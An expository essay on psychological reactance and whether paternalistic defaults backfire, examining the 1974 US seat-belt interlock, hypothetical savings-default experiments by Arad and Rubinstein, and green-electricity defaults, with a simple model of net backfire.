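# Psychological reactance and backfire against paternalistic defaults

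## What reactance is, and what it means for a default to backfire

A default is the option that applies if a person does nothing. An employer may enrol new staff in a pension plan unless they object, a printer may use both sides of the sheet until somebody changes the setting, and a program may refuse to delete a file until the user confirms. A default is protective, or paternalistic, when whoever sets it means to shield people from harm and leaves them free to change it. Governments, employers and software makers have set such defaults, or similar ones, for car safety, retirement saving, organ donation and computer security.

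Paternalistic defaults are attractive because many people keep them and nobody has to forbid anything. The usual objection is that people dislike being steered, and that some will do the opposite out of defiance. Psychologists call this psychological reactance, the anger and urge to resist that people feel when they think somebody is threatening or removing a freedom. The theory goes back to a 1966 book by the psychologist Jack Brehm. It is hard to settle whether reactance makes protective defaults backfire, partly because writers use "backfire" for different things: a survey respondent disapproving, a user switching a setting off, and a policy protecting fewer people than no policy would have.

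### Why people keep a default

In *Automatically Green*, a law-review article on environmental policy, Sunstein and Reisch (2014) attribute the influence of defaults to suggestion, inertia and loss aversion. Their running example is a household choosing between "green" electricity, which pollutes less, and "gray" electricity, which costs less. A supplier can ask each household to choose (active choice), or it can enroll everyone in one kind and let them opt out (a default).

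Inertia is largely a matter of effort. Nelson-Poteet (2025), in *Nudgeable, to a Degree*, a master's thesis on dormitory thermostats at the University of Delaware, distinguishes the physical effort of making a change from the mental effort of working out what to change to. A person can prefer another option and still keep the default because the gain isn't worth the effort. Suggestion means that people read the default as advice, presuming that whoever set it gave the matter some thought. In Nelson-Poteet's review of earlier work, this idea has experimental support in organ donation, but less in printer use and retirement saving.

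Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. People measure gains and losses from the default. A household that starts on green power sees leaving it as giving up cleaner air, while one that starts on gray power sees switching as a higher bill. Loss aversion strengthens some defaults more than others. Nelson-Poteet doubts that it matters much for room temperature, because a thermostat setting is not a possession that people could lose.

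People may also stay with a default because they don't know they can change it, so staying is weak evidence of consent. In some of the 566 dormitory rooms in Nelson-Poteet's experiment, the university's facilities staff remotely reset the thermostats to cooler settings, either every weekday or twice a week. Residents could shift the temperature by up to 3°F in either direction. In the rooms that went straight to the coolest setting, the average setting in the first week was within 0.2°F of the default. But the repeated resets themselves pulled the average towards the default, and some residents left the thermostat alone only because they did not believe they could change it.

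People irritated by a default will show it in their behavior only if they know the setting exists, find it, and care enough to change it.

### Brehm's theory

*Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026), a handbook chapter that reviews the research since Brehm, describes reactance theory as a sequence. A person believes they have a freedom, which requires knowing of it and feeling able to use it. Something then threatens or eliminates that freedom. The person feels reactance and tries to get the freedom back.

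An outright ban eliminates a freedom, whereas a default that people can change can at most threaten one. Someone who never thought of the decision as theirs has no freedom to defend. In *Nudges that fail*, Sunstein (2017) attributes the failures of defaults mainly to strong preferences that people already had and to "counternudges", meaning successful efforts to persuade people to choose the other way. He lists reactance among the lesser causes and says it appears to be rare.

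De Jonge, Zeelenberg and Verlegh (2018), in *Putting the public back in behavioral public policy*, answer that reactance depends on the freedom people perceive. The impression that somebody is trying to influence them is enough, even if no option has been removed. This seems to be the right reading of the theory, but it doesn't refute Sunstein's claim about frequency, because a reaction can be possible and still be uncommon.

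In Brehm's account, the strength of reactance depends on how much the freedom matters to the person and how serious the threat is. Rosenberg and colleagues report good support for the ideas that more severe threats arouse more reactance and that people resist more when they notice an intent to persuade. Brehm also expected more reactance when nothing else could satisfy the same need (as when a hungry person loses their only food rather than one dish of several), but few researchers have tested this. One early study supports the proposal that reactance grows with the proportion of a person's freedoms under threat, and at least one other contradicts it.

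Much of the later work compares messages full of "must" and "should" with messages that use "perhaps" and "maybe". In a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu, college students drank more after a forceful anti-drinking message than after a mild one. A closing reminder that the choice is the reader's own often softens the reaction, but when the message was already mild, it can fail to help or make the reaction worse. These results apply only partly to defaults. Many defaults come with no message, so there may be no "must" to resent, but a person who later discovers such a default may find it suspicious that nobody mentioned it.

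People can restore a threatened freedom directly by doing what the threat was meant to prevent, which Brehm named the boomerang effect. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a 1989 study in which students who became too young to drink when the legal age rose from 18 to 21 drank more. Breaking that prohibition took some trouble, but defying a default may take only one click. An easy exit therefore makes the threat smaller, but it also means that defiance takes almost no effort. People may also disparage whoever issued the threat, want the restricted option more, or encourage others to take it. If every attempt fails, they may stop resisting and feel defeated, so calm behaviour is not proof that nobody minded.

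### How researchers measure it

Brehm thought nobody could measure reactance itself. Early experimenters inferred it from its supposed results, such as a boomerang effect or a growing attraction to the forbidden option. This makes it hard to tell whether reactance caused people to reject a default, because the rejection is both the evidence for reactance and the thing to be explained.

In 2005, Dillard and Shen tested four models of what reactance consists of and found the most support for a blend of anger and negative thoughts. A comparison of measures and a 2013 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) also supported the blend. Researchers usually measure the anger with four questionnaire items. They measure the thoughts either by having coders rate what participants write down or by asking participants to rate their own thinking, and they still disagree about which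 method is better.

Freedom threat, the perception that someone is trying to decide for you, is distinct from reactance and comes before it. Researchers ask about it directly and then check whether it predicts the anger and negative thoughts. Students in Nelson-Poteet's dormitories rated statements such as "This study tried to make decisions for me" and "This study tried to manipulate me". Their view of the experiment was on average neutral to slightly positive, which does not suggest much reactance, at least in cool weather. Nelson-Poteet abandoned a warm-weather pilot after a week because so many students complained about the temperature of their rooms.

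Another instrument, the Salzburg State Reactance Scale, has ten items and can be used for situations beyond persuasive messages. Some researchers measure changes in heart rate and have found that people respond immediately to a threat to their own freedom but after a delay to a threat to someone else's.

All of these concern a reaction to a particular event. Trait reactance is a person's lasting tendency to react this way, and researchers measure it by asking how much people agree with general statements. The Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, from 1989, originally had 14 statements. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used an 11-item version with statements such as "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I find contradicting others stimulating". In a related protocol, *Reactance to Social Authority in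 Entertainment-Education Media*, participants answer on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

The trait scales predict some things. In a 2024 study that Rosenberg and colleagues describe, a message that presented COVID-19 vaccination as mandatory aroused more reactance than one that presented it as voluntary, but only among people who scored higher on trait reactance. Jung and Mellers, in a 2016 survey of American attitudes that de Jonge and colleagues discuss, found that reactant people gave less support to nudges (interventions such as defaults that steer people without forbidding anything). But the scales also have serious critics. Silvia found in 2006 that responses to reactance-inducing messages were not consistently related to Hong scores. Miron and Brehm complained in the same year that trait scales explain little and may only pick up general emotion. A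 2020 analysis that fitted a single underlying factor to the Hong scale found that the factor accounted for little of the variation in people's answers. So a group's high score on trait reactance doesn't show that its members will switch off a given safeguard, and neither does a study of their attitudes.

### Other reasons to override a default

An override is any act of changing or switching off a default, whatever the reason. Reactance is one reason, but at least four others lead to the same observable act.

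The simplest explanation is that the default does not fit the person. In *Testing the effect of defaults on the thermostat settings of OECD employees*, for example, Brown, Johnstone and colleagues (2013) ran a randomised controlled experiment in an office building of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. They changed the default thermostat settings during the winter heating season and observed for six weeks what employees chose. Lowering the default by 1°C lowered the chosen setting by only 0.38°C on average. They attribute 65% of that fall, about 0.25°C, to the occupants' behaviour (p = 0.044, just under the usual 0.05 threshold). The rest presumably reflects the thermostats' maximum setting, which the analysis had to account for.

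Unexpectedly, lowering the default by 1° reduced chosen settings more than lowering it by 2°. People who had often adjusted their thermostats before the experiment were less influenced by the new default. The OECD's working-paper version, also titled *Testing the Effect of Defaults on the Thermostat Settings of OECD Employees*, adds that the pattern did not differ between shared and single offices.

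As Nelson-Poteet recounts it, Brown and colleagues suggest that people don't notice temperature differences within a certain range. If the default temperature is cut slightly, it stays within that range and people leave it alone. If it is cut further, they feel cold and turn the heating up. Brown and colleagues also suggest that a gradual change may widen the range, up to a point.

Reactance could also explain these results, since a 2° cut is a bigger imposition than a 1° cut and a bigger threat should arouse more resistance. Thermostat settings alone can't rule this out, but discomfort explains the pattern without it, and the frequent adjusters were already changing the setting before any experimenter had interfered with it. The two explanations also predict different adjustments. Someone who is cold stops when the room is warm enough, whereas someone who is protesting has a motive to go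 past the old setting. Nelson-Poteet says that the more extreme treatments produced a boomerang effect, but a smaller reduction after the larger cut is a weaker effect in the intended direction, not a boomerang.

Poor fit and reactance can occur together. Nelson-Poteet cites a 2023 study of smart thermostats by Heatherly, Baker and Canfield, who found that settings outside the user's preferred range induced reactance and made overrides more likely. In such cases, a better-fitting default may remove the anger along with the discomfort.

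Another reason is that the protection itself takes effort. Effort normally keeps people in a default, because only leaving requires a step. Some protective defaults reverse this. If a program demands a password every time a user performs a routine task, turning the demand off once takes less work than entering the password every day. The user who turns it off may have no feelings about freedom, and would happily keep a protection that took no time.

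People may also distrust whoever set the default. If a default is a recommendation, one from an organisation they suspect of bad faith is a reason to choose something else. De Jonge and colleagues describe experiments by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which people judged a nudge largely by what they thought of its goal or its political sponsor, a pattern that disappeared when the experimenters removed the partisan cues from the description. A distrustful person should accept the same default from a source they trust, whereas a person experiencing reactance objects to the steering itself and may, as de Jonge and colleagues note, even choose an objectively worse option to regain a sense of control. Distrust and reactance are hard to separate in practice, since people are probably quickest to see a threat to their freedom when they already distrust the source.

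Finally, people may have stopped paying attention to a prompt. Some protective defaults block an action until the user approves it, like the approval prompts that AI coding agents issue before they act. People who see the same prompt repeatedly tend to stop attending to it, which is known as habituation, and they approve without reading or turn the prompt off. Habituation is nearly the opposite of reactance, which requires that the person notice the threat and mind it. But repetition may not always have this effect. Siegel and Rosenberg proposed in 2025 that two threats in close succession make a person more sensitive to later ones, provided the first arouses reactance that has not yet worn off. Researchers have to test case by case whether repeated prompts lead to habituation or reactance.

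### Resentment, override and net backfire

People can feel resentment without acting on it. De Jonge and colleagues mention a study by Arad and Rubinstein in which a sizeable share of people objected to nudges towards goals they themselves supported, such as saving more or eating better. De Jonge and colleagues are too quick to treat concern about manipulation as reactance, because someone can disapprove of a policy in a questionnaire without feeling anger or any urge to defy it. People can also override a default without resenting it, as the thermostats show.

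Net backfire is a claim about totals. A default backfires, in this sense, if it leaves fewer people protected than there would be without it. The arithmetic is short. Let *p* be the share of people who would choose the protection unprompted. Let *q* be the share of those people who leave the protective default in protest. Let *a* be the share of everybody else, the people who would not have chosen the protection, who go along with the default. The protected share under the default is then

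*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Without the default it is *p*. The default therefore gains (1 − *p*)*a* and loses *pq*, so it backfires only if *pq* exceeds (1 − *p*)*a*.

Suppose 40% of people would protect themselves without the default (*p* = 0.4). Under the default, a fifth of them opt out in protest (*q* = 0.2) and three-quarters of the other 60% go along with it (*a* = 0.75). The protected share is 0.32 + 0.45 = 0.77, so the default raises protection from 40% to 77%. Now suppose 90% would protect themselves without it (*p* = 0.9), a fifth of them again opt out in protest (*q* = 0.2), and half of the other 10% go along (*a* = 0.5). The protected share is 0.72 + 0.05 = 0.77, so the default lowers protection from 90% to 77%.

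In both cases, 23% of people override the default, and the rate of protest among those who would have protected themselves is the same. Yet the policy nearly doubles protection in one case and does net harm in the other. Even a high override rate doesn't show that a default backfired unless we know what people would have done without it. Finding that out takes a comparison group, or at least good figures from before the default.

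The examples also differ in how much protest it would take for the default to backfire. Where only 40% would protect themselves, the default cannot backfire, because even if all of them opted out in protest, the people who went along would still make up 45%. In the other case, the default backfires if little more than one in eighteen of the people who would have protected themselves opt out in protest. Reactance is therefore most dangerous to a protective default where most people already protect themselves, which is also where the default has the least to add.

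A default that increases protection overall can still lead some people to give it up. In the favourable example, 8 people in 100 give up a protection they would have chosen for themselves, while 45 gain one they would not have chosen. A critic may think the 8 matter more than the net gain suggests, especially if the harm is severe.

A net backfire does not by itself show reactance. When a default fits people poorly, the result is mainly a low *a*, because people who never wanted the protection decline it, and the total is no worse than before. The total can fall below *p* only if some people who would have protected themselves no longer do. They could be angry at the imposition, but they could also distrust the sponsor, and careful people who have seen too many prompts may start clicking past them. To distinguish these causes, an investigator has to ask people at the time whether they felt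 that someone was deciding for them and whether it made them angry.

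## The 1974 seat-belt interlock in American cars

From August 1973, the US government required new cars to have a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had pulled out or buckled their belts. Fourteen months later, Congress barred the requirement. The episode is a good test of backfire because researchers observed drivers' behavior as well as asking their opinions.

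The interlock took away the option of starting the car unbelted, so it was not a true default. If reactance theory is right, removing an option should provoke people more than preselecting one, so a backfire should be easier to find with the interlock than with a milder device.

### The rule

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s. *Safety Belt Interlock System* (Westefeld and Phillips, 1975), a survey for the Department of Transportation, reports that about one car occupant in five used a lap belt if the car had one, and one in twenty used a shoulder belt. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for car safety, preferred passive restraints such as air bags, which protect people who do nothing. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose between passive restraints and a warning light with a buzzer, and nearly all chose the buzzer. Drivers soon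 learned to silence it for good by tying a knot in the belt or buckling it behind the seat.

The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology, describes the interlock as a stopgap that NHTSA ordered for all 1974 models when passive restraints fell behind schedule. Each time a sensor detected that someone had sat down, the starter worked only if that person's belt was then pulled more than four inches from its stowed position or buckled. A permanent knot in the belt therefore no longer worked. But the device could not detect whether the belt was across anyone's body, so a driver could still buckle it behind their back or sit on it. For this reason, Chrysler's chief safety engineer, Roy Haeusler, called the interlock a reminder and not a "compeller" in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet*.

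NHTSA had little evidence about how car owners would react. The Transportation Research Board found only one study that the agency had funded beforehand, and it used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about half of trips in cars with buzzers, and 56% of trips in cars with interlocks. The difference between buzzers and interlocks was not statistically significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in a car of their own. Their answers were a useful warning because renters have less reason than owners to tamper with a car.

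### The repeal

Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, report that many people resented the interlock because they felt forced to fasten their belts, and that some wrote to their Congressmen. *SAFETY*, a 1974 TIME news report, credits the "volume and vehemence" of this mail with moving the House of Representatives, which voted 339 to 49 for an amendment to end the requirement. The amendment would also have ended the buzzer and made air bags optional, though few members seem to have noticed the air bag provision.

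The ban became law as part of S. 355, a bill that began in the Senate as a measure on repairing defective cars. As Westefeld and Phillips explain in their 1976 report, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. A White House memorandum to the President, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), summarised the provision a little loosely as one that "prohibits the use of seat belt interlock or continuous buzzer systems".

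In *Statement by the President*, President Gerald Ford (1974) objected that the interlock was "intensely unpopular" and "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual". He then urged all Americans to wear their belts. Ford objected to compulsion rather than to belts, as a person experiencing reactance might, but his statement is evidence of what a politician thought drivers felt and doesn't show why they disabled the device.

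### What happened to belt use

Robertson (1975), in *Safety belt use in automobiles with starter-interlock and buzzer-light reminder systems*, compared belt use across model years at 138 sites in and around six cities, including Baltimore, Houston and Los Angeles. Among drivers of 1974 cars with interlocks, 48% wore both lap and shoulder belts and another 11% wore only the lap belt. The total, 59%, was about twice the 28% in 1973 cars, which had the buzzer. Belt use in 1972 cars was 25% with a buzzer and 23% without one, so the buzzer had made almost no difference.

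Besides the interlock, 1974 cars had a new one-piece belt whose shoulder part did not detach. Most belted drivers of 1973 cars had left the shoulder belt off, so the new design must explain some of the rise in shoulder-belt use from 7% to 48%. The rise in people wearing any belt is a fairer measure of the interlock's effect.

Westefeld and Phillips had observers stand at intersections in 19 metropolitan areas and record belt use by drivers and front passengers. The observers made 29,751 observations of 1974 cars between February and October 1974, and each car's model year was checked against state registration records. In February, 76% of people in 1974 cars wore some kind of belt, but by October only 51% did. In 1973 cars the figure stayed between 24% and 28%. By June 1975, belt use had fallen to 43% in 1974 cars and 20% in 1973 cars.

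They also telephoned 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars and found that 59% had an unfavourable impression of the interlock and 36% a favourable one. Even among drivers who usually wore both belts, 41% disliked it. Based on their figures, about half of all the drivers who disliked the interlock usually wore a belt anyway.

These interviews give approximate values for the quantities in the formula for net backfire. Of the drivers interviewed, 2,006 also had, or used to have, an older car, and 36% of them had usually worn a belt in it (*p* = 0.36). Of those, 12% no longer did so in the 1974 car. Some must have stopped for reasons other than protest, so *q*, the share who gave up in protest, is at most 0.12. Of the 64% who had not usually worn a belt, 52% now did (*a* = 0.52). In total, 90 drivers gave up belts and 666 took them up, so the belted share rose from 36% to 65%. The drivers reported their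 own belt use, and Westefeld and Phillips caution that they cannot separate cause from effect. Even so, the losses would have to be more than seven times as large to cancel the gains.

Much of the gain in belt use wore off. Robertson, in *Automobile Seat Belt Use After the Interlock*, found that two-thirds of drivers of 1976 cars wore no belt, with similar results for 1974 and 1975 cars, compared with more than three-quarters of drivers of older cars. A later government survey, reported by Automotive Fleet, put belt use at 29.2% in 1974 models and 21.1% in 1976 models. The interlock cars kept a small advantage, so the interlock did not produce a net backfire in those cars.

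### Why owners disabled it

A third of the drivers in the 1974 telephone survey said somebody had disabled their interlock, usually by unplugging the seat sensor. Another 13% bypassed it, for example by hooking the belt to the door handle. A further 23% said they would like to disable the interlock but had not done so. About a third of these had never got around to it, so inertia kept the interlock working for some drivers who wanted it disabled.

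Interviewers asked the drivers who had disabled or fooled the device, 46% of the sample, why they had done so. Only 5% of the sample gave an answer that the interviewers recorded as "opposed on principle", meaning that they did not want to be forced and wanted freedom of choice. Inconvenience (12%), physical discomfort (12%) and short trips (11%) were all more common reasons. Reactance might also explain the 10% who expressed a general dislike. Counting all of them, reactance explains at most 15% of the sample, or a third of those who bypassed the device.

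This may still be too low, because people who feel defiant may report discomfort. In the 1976 report, 78% of the drivers whom Westefeld and Phillips classed as favourable to belts found the shoulder harness at least fairly comfortable, compared with 28% of those they classed as hostile. Some hostile drivers may have disliked belts because the harness hurt, but discomfort is unlikely to account for a gap this wide.

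Mechanical faults explain part of the disabling. Nineteen percent of the drivers reported a malfunction, and 9% had a car that would not start even with the belt fastened. Half of the drivers with a fault had not had it fixed. A driver whose car would not start with the belt fastened could disconnect the interlock simply to get the car working. But even if every driver who reported a fault had disabled or fooled the interlock, they would make up fewer than half of those who did.

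The device could also get in the way when it was working as designed. Six percent of the sample had disabled or fooled it so they could start the engine for a special purpose, such as warming it up or moving the car in the driveway. The seat sensor presumably could not tell a heavy bag of shopping from a passenger either, but the survey had no category for parcels, so it is unknown how often they caused the problem. Disabling rose with mileage, from 28% of people who drove under 10,000 miles a year to 43% of those who drove 20,000 or more. This fits annoyance that built up with use somewhat better than a one-time reaction to a loss of freedom.

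The largest factor was probably that many people already disliked belts. Of the 708 drivers in the older-car comparison who wore no belt in their 1974 car, 618 had not usually worn one before, so anger at the government is not needed to explain why most of them went without one.

### The interlock against the buzzer

After the ban, carmakers sold some 1975 models with the starter interlock disconnected but with a light and buzzer that stayed on until the belt was fastened. As with the interlock, drivers had to sit down before buckling up. Cars built after February 1975 had a new system, with a light and buzzer that lasted four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips could therefore compare devices within one model year by telephoning 3,153 owners and drivers of 1975 cars.

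| System on delivery | Usually wore a belt | Favourable to belts | Neutral | Hostile to belts | System disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous light and buzzer | 70% | 94% | 69% | 13% | 20% |
| Interlock | 50% | 84% | 54% | 9% | 36% |
| Light and buzzer for 4–8 seconds | 33% | 71% | 15% | 5% | 4% |

The three middle columns give belt use within each group of drivers. Of the drivers whose cars came with no warning system, 24% wore belts.

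The buzzer, which only reminded drivers to buckle up, did better than the interlock, which kept the car from starting until they did, and fewer owners disabled the buzzer. Reactance theory predicts this pattern, which is the best evidence for reactance in the episode. However, drivers were not randomly assigned to the two systems. The buzzer cars were sold only for a short time, and interlock owners had had their cars about a month longer on average. A third of the men who reported a disabled system said the dealer had done it, which suggests that some of the disabling took little determination. The grouping of drivers by attitude is also partly circular, because three of the four questions it used were about the system in the driver's own car.

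The loss of reminders could also explain the lower belt use. Thirty-six percent of the interlock cars had ended up with no warning system, while only 6% had lost the interlock but kept the continuous buzzer. Owners who objected only to a car that would not start therefore usually lost the reminder as well, and may then have forgotten or neglected their belts like anybody else. Anger at the interlock could have reduced belt use in this way without anyone refusing to wear a belt out of defiance.

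### The reminders that followed

Congress had barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or the continuous buzzer, which was less hated and more effective. The buzzer's replacement, a reminder lasting four to eight seconds, hardly worked. In a 1976 experiment that the Transportation Research Board describes, Westefeld and Phillips fitted rental cars at the Phoenix airport with different reminders. Drivers wore both belts in 13.1% of cars with the eight-second light and chime and in 12.8% of cars with no reminder, an insignificant difference. The Board could find no empirical justification for that duration, yet the standard was still in force in 2004. If the interlock backfired, it did so by causing anger that led Congress to rule out a buzzer that might have protected more people.

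The Board blames the interlock's poor reception on its rapid introduction without adequate field trials, at a time when belts were clumsy and much of the public doubted their value. It recommends weighing effectiveness against intrusiveness more carefully, and notes that NHTSA and the carmakers were still wary of intrusive devices thirty years later.

Americans still disliked compulsion after the interlock ended. In a 1978 national survey, they preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that forced people to wear belts, whether by interlocks or by laws with fines. Yet from the mid-1980s most states passed such laws, and the Board credits the laws and their enforcement with much of the rise in observed belt use to 75% in 2002. A fine is harder to avoid than an interlock with a sensor that can be unplugged, so Americans evidently tolerated compulsion once the belts were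 more comfortable and more people believed in them.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has since tested a milder interlock that lets the engine start but keeps the car out of gear. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that the Institute recruited 32 Maryland drivers who had recently been cited for not wearing a belt and admitted they did not always buckle up. The Institute concluded that the device could increase belt use. But the trial was short and used volunteers, and the drivers of 1974 had shown that a good first response can fade within months once people own the car and know how to unplug the interlock.

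## A savings default turned down because the government set it

Drivers who unplugged the seat-belt interlock could complain of faulty sensors and uncomfortable harnesses as well as compulsion, and the surveys could not fully separate these motives. An experiment can more easily separate such motives by giving everyone the same option and varying only how it is offered. Arad and Rubinstein (2018) tried this with a hypothetical savings plan in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*. Fewer students accepted the plan when the government had made it the default than when they could join it on their own initiative.

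### The savings plan

Arad and Rubinstein recruited undergraduates by e-mail at two universities each in Germany, Israel and the United States. The students answered online, and one in twenty received about $30, regardless of their answers. Excluding the 5% who spent the least time on the opening screen left 1,117 participants.

The students imagined working for a firm that let them put between 0% and 8% of their salary into a special savings account. The account paid attractive interest, but they could not touch the money for ten years. At first, employees had to pick a rate every month. Then, under a new arrangement, the firm deducted 8% automatically. Employees could cancel this with a single instruction and go back to picking a rate each month.

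Arad and Rubinstein randomly divided the students in each country into three groups. In one, the government was not involved, and students said whether they would join the arrangement. In the other two, the government required employers to make 8% the default, and students said whether they would opt out. One of these two groups gave its opinion of the requirement before choosing, and the other afterwards. The group without government involvement also gave its opinion of such a requirement at the end.

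| | Germany | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would join, no government order | 74% of 96 | 79% of 159 | 78% of 111 |
| Would keep the government's default, opinion asked first | 42% of 117 | 70% of 150 | 60% of 102 |
| Would keep the government's default, opinion asked afterwards | 55% of 132 | 68% of 153 | 65% of 97 |
| Negative opinion of the government's default, all groups | 53% | 28% | 42% |

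With the two government groups combined, acceptance was about 25 percentage points lower in Germany, 16 in the United States and 10 in Israel. All three differences were statistically significant, though the Israeli one only at the 5% level.

This appears to be a net backfire. The share of students who want the arrangement anyway (*p*), estimated from those who chose without a government order, was between 0.74 and 0.79. If nobody who would have declined the arrangement kept it merely because it was the default (*a* = 0), the government's order put off about a third of the willing students in Germany, a fifth in the United States and an eighth in Israel. If some did, the order must have put off even more.

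However, the students who opted out went back to choosing a savings rate each month, and they could still choose 8%. The experiment therefore shows that they rejected an arrangement for saving, but it does not show how much less they would have saved.

### What people object to

Many of the students who wanted the arrangement disliked having the government set it up. Among those who said they would join without a government order, 59% in Germany, 42% in the United States and 26% in Israel had a negative opinion of such an order, so their objection can't have been to the plan itself.

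Arad and Rubinstein did not ask these students for their reasons, so the reasons they report come from a separate study of 587 students. That study described a plan by the government, or in another version the employer, to reduce unhealthy eating by having workplace cafeterias play background music that unconsciously puts people off unhealthy food. When the government was behind the music, 35% of the German students, 45% of the Israelis and 31% of the Americans viewed it negatively. Across the savings and music studies, between 28% and 53% disliked the government's intervention. Hardly anyone objected to the goal of healthier eating, and at most 6% in any country disliked a requirement to put green labels on healthy food.

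The students also rated their agreement with four criticisms: that diet is not the government's business, that the government should not influence people without their knowledge, that people would stop taking responsibility for their health, and that the government would go on to do the same where there is no agreement on the right choice. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that opposition comes mainly from concern about manipulation and from the last criticism, the slippery slope. Their regressions support the claim about manipulation in Germany and Israel, but in the United States manipulation had little effect once the other criticisms were taken into account. The slippery-slope concern was significant only at the lenient 10% level, in Israel and the United States. About half of the students who did not oppose the music were also worried about manipulation.

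Students reacted more mildly when an employer chose the music. Negative opinions fell to 18% in Israel, 14% in the United States and 25% in Germany, though the difference in Germany was too small to be conclusive. German and Israeli students agreed more strongly that diet was none of the employer's business than that it was none of the government's, yet the Israeli students, at least, minded the employer's music less. Fear of a slippery slope may explain this, since it was not a main reason for opposing the employer's music.

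Employees know about a savings default and can cancel it, so music that affects people unconsciously is a poor comparison. Yan and Yates (2019) provide better evidence on defaults in *Improving acceptability of nudges*. They surveyed American online workers about organ donation, carbon offsets for flights and retirement saving, with about 600 respondents on each subject. Each respondent read about an opt-in policy or one of three opt-out policies. One opt-out policy came with an explanation of its purpose, another with a reminder that leaving was easy, and the third with information about why participation mattered.

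Respondents rated the policies on scales from 1 to 5. For organ donation, "restriction of freedom of choice" averaged 1.54 under opt-in and between 2.87 and 3.09 under the three opt-out versions. Ratings for deception and manipulation rose from 1.93 to at least 3.33, and approval fell from 4.11 to 3.30 or less. Respondents still thought opt-out would be more effective. They also expected refusing to take more work under opt-out, even when the description stressed that it was easy. The differences were smaller for carbon offsets. For retirement saving, Yan and Yates found that explaining the default's purpose or stressing how easy it was to opt out addressed people's concerns better than educating them about the subject did.

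People can find a default intrusive and still support it. In a 2015 survey by Hagman and colleagues, which Yan and Yates review, 63% of Swedes supported opt-out organ donation although 79% thought it intruded on individual freedom. Among Americans, support for opt-out retirement saving was 54% in one survey and around 70% in another. The 42% of American students who disliked Arad and Rubinstein's savings default is roughly consistent with the lower figure.

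All these respondents judged a policy from a description. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, studied how people expect a default to affect their sense of autonomy, and they warn against treating that expectation as a substitute for the experience. People often don't notice real defaults. The expectation still matters politically, because voters judge a policy before they have lived under it.

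### Whether the refusals show reactance

Arad and Rubinstein cautiously infer reactance from the lower acceptance in the savings experiment, saying that the difference "may reflect" it. They did not ask the students whether they felt angry or thought that somebody was trying to decide for them.

Their inference has considerable support. Students were randomly assigned to hear about a government order or not, so about the same proportion of each group should have wanted the plan, and poor fit can't explain the difference in acceptance. Effort can't explain it either, since ticking one answer took no more work than ticking another, and habituation can't, since each student chose only once. The three countries also rank in the same order on disapproval and on the drop in acceptance, with Germany highest on both and Israel lowest. Three countries are a small sample, but the pattern is what one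 would expect if resentment caused the refusals.

Distrust would produce the same results. A student who hears that the government wants 8% of everyone's salary locked away for ten years may wonder what the government gets out of it. In two laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that defaults carry more information when the person setting them and the person choosing have more similar interests, and that this affects people's willingness to accept a default. Krijnen (2018) argues that people may also consider the policymaker's beliefs and intentions, and what others will infer from their choice, which can lead them to choose the opposite of what the policymaker wanted.

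The study had no group in which the employer set the same 8% default without a government order. A drop in acceptance in that group would have suggested that students were reacting to the default, while no drop would have suggested that they were reacting to the government. The existing groups can't separate these explanations, because the students without an order had neither government involvement nor a default. The milder reaction to employers in the music study makes distrust of government a more plausible explanation, but reactance theory can also explain that difference, since a government order may seem a more serious threat.

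The questions also differed. One group was asked whether they would join and the others whether they would leave, and asking people whether they would leave may give them the idea. The order of the questions also mattered in Germany, where 55% of students kept the default if they chose before giving their opinion and 42% if they gave their opinion first. On a simple test, chance would produce a difference this large only about one time in twenty-five. Students who had just been asked to judge the government were perhaps readier to act on that judgement, and employees aren't asked for their opinion before deciding whether to stay in a savings plan.

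The most serious weakness is that participants only said what they would do, and no money was saved. Joining and leaving each took a moment, whereas a real employee can put either off. This probably inflated both the sign-up and cancellation rates, since people often don't follow through on either. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that automatic enrolment might be less effective than simply proposing that people join. Their experiment can't support that as a prediction about real pension plans, because it removed the inertia that makes automatic enrolment effective.

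The use of student participants matters less for whether a government order can put people off than for how many people it puts off. Many of the students had presumably never earned a salary from which 8% could be deducted. The drop in Germany was two and a half times the drop in Israel, so there is little reason to expect any of these figures to hold for middle-aged employees.

### Green electricity at an extra cost

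Hedlin and Sunstein (2016), in *Does Active Choosing Promote Green Energy Use?*, also inferred reactance from hypothetical choices. They randomly assigned 1,245 Americans, about 200 per group, to one of six descriptions of an energy programme. Two descriptions moved households to green electricity unless they opted out, two kept them on standard electricity unless they opted in, and two required them to choose one or the other. In each pair, one description offered green electricity at the household's current price and the other at $25 a month more.

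When green electricity cost no more, people chose it as often under a green default as under active choice, where everyone was asked to choose. When it cost $25 extra, 56% chose it under active choice, 39% under the green default and 26% under the standard default, according to Hedlin's account in Angle's *Is guilt a good motivator for pro-social behaviour?* (2015). The green default therefore raised uptake by 13 points compared with the standard default, but it backfired compared with active choice, lowering uptake by 17 points.

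Participants also rated how guilty they felt about not choosing green electricity, from 1 to 6, and how much they approved of the policy, from 1 to 7. At the higher price, they felt less guilty under the green default than under active choice. They also approved of the green default less than the standard default, but only when green electricity cost extra. Hedlin and Sunstein take both results as signs of reactance, and Hedlin suspects that a small minority was upset enough to opt out and give the lowest possible rating. But people can feel less guilty without feeling angry, and they may disapprove of automatic enrolment at $300 a year because of the cost.

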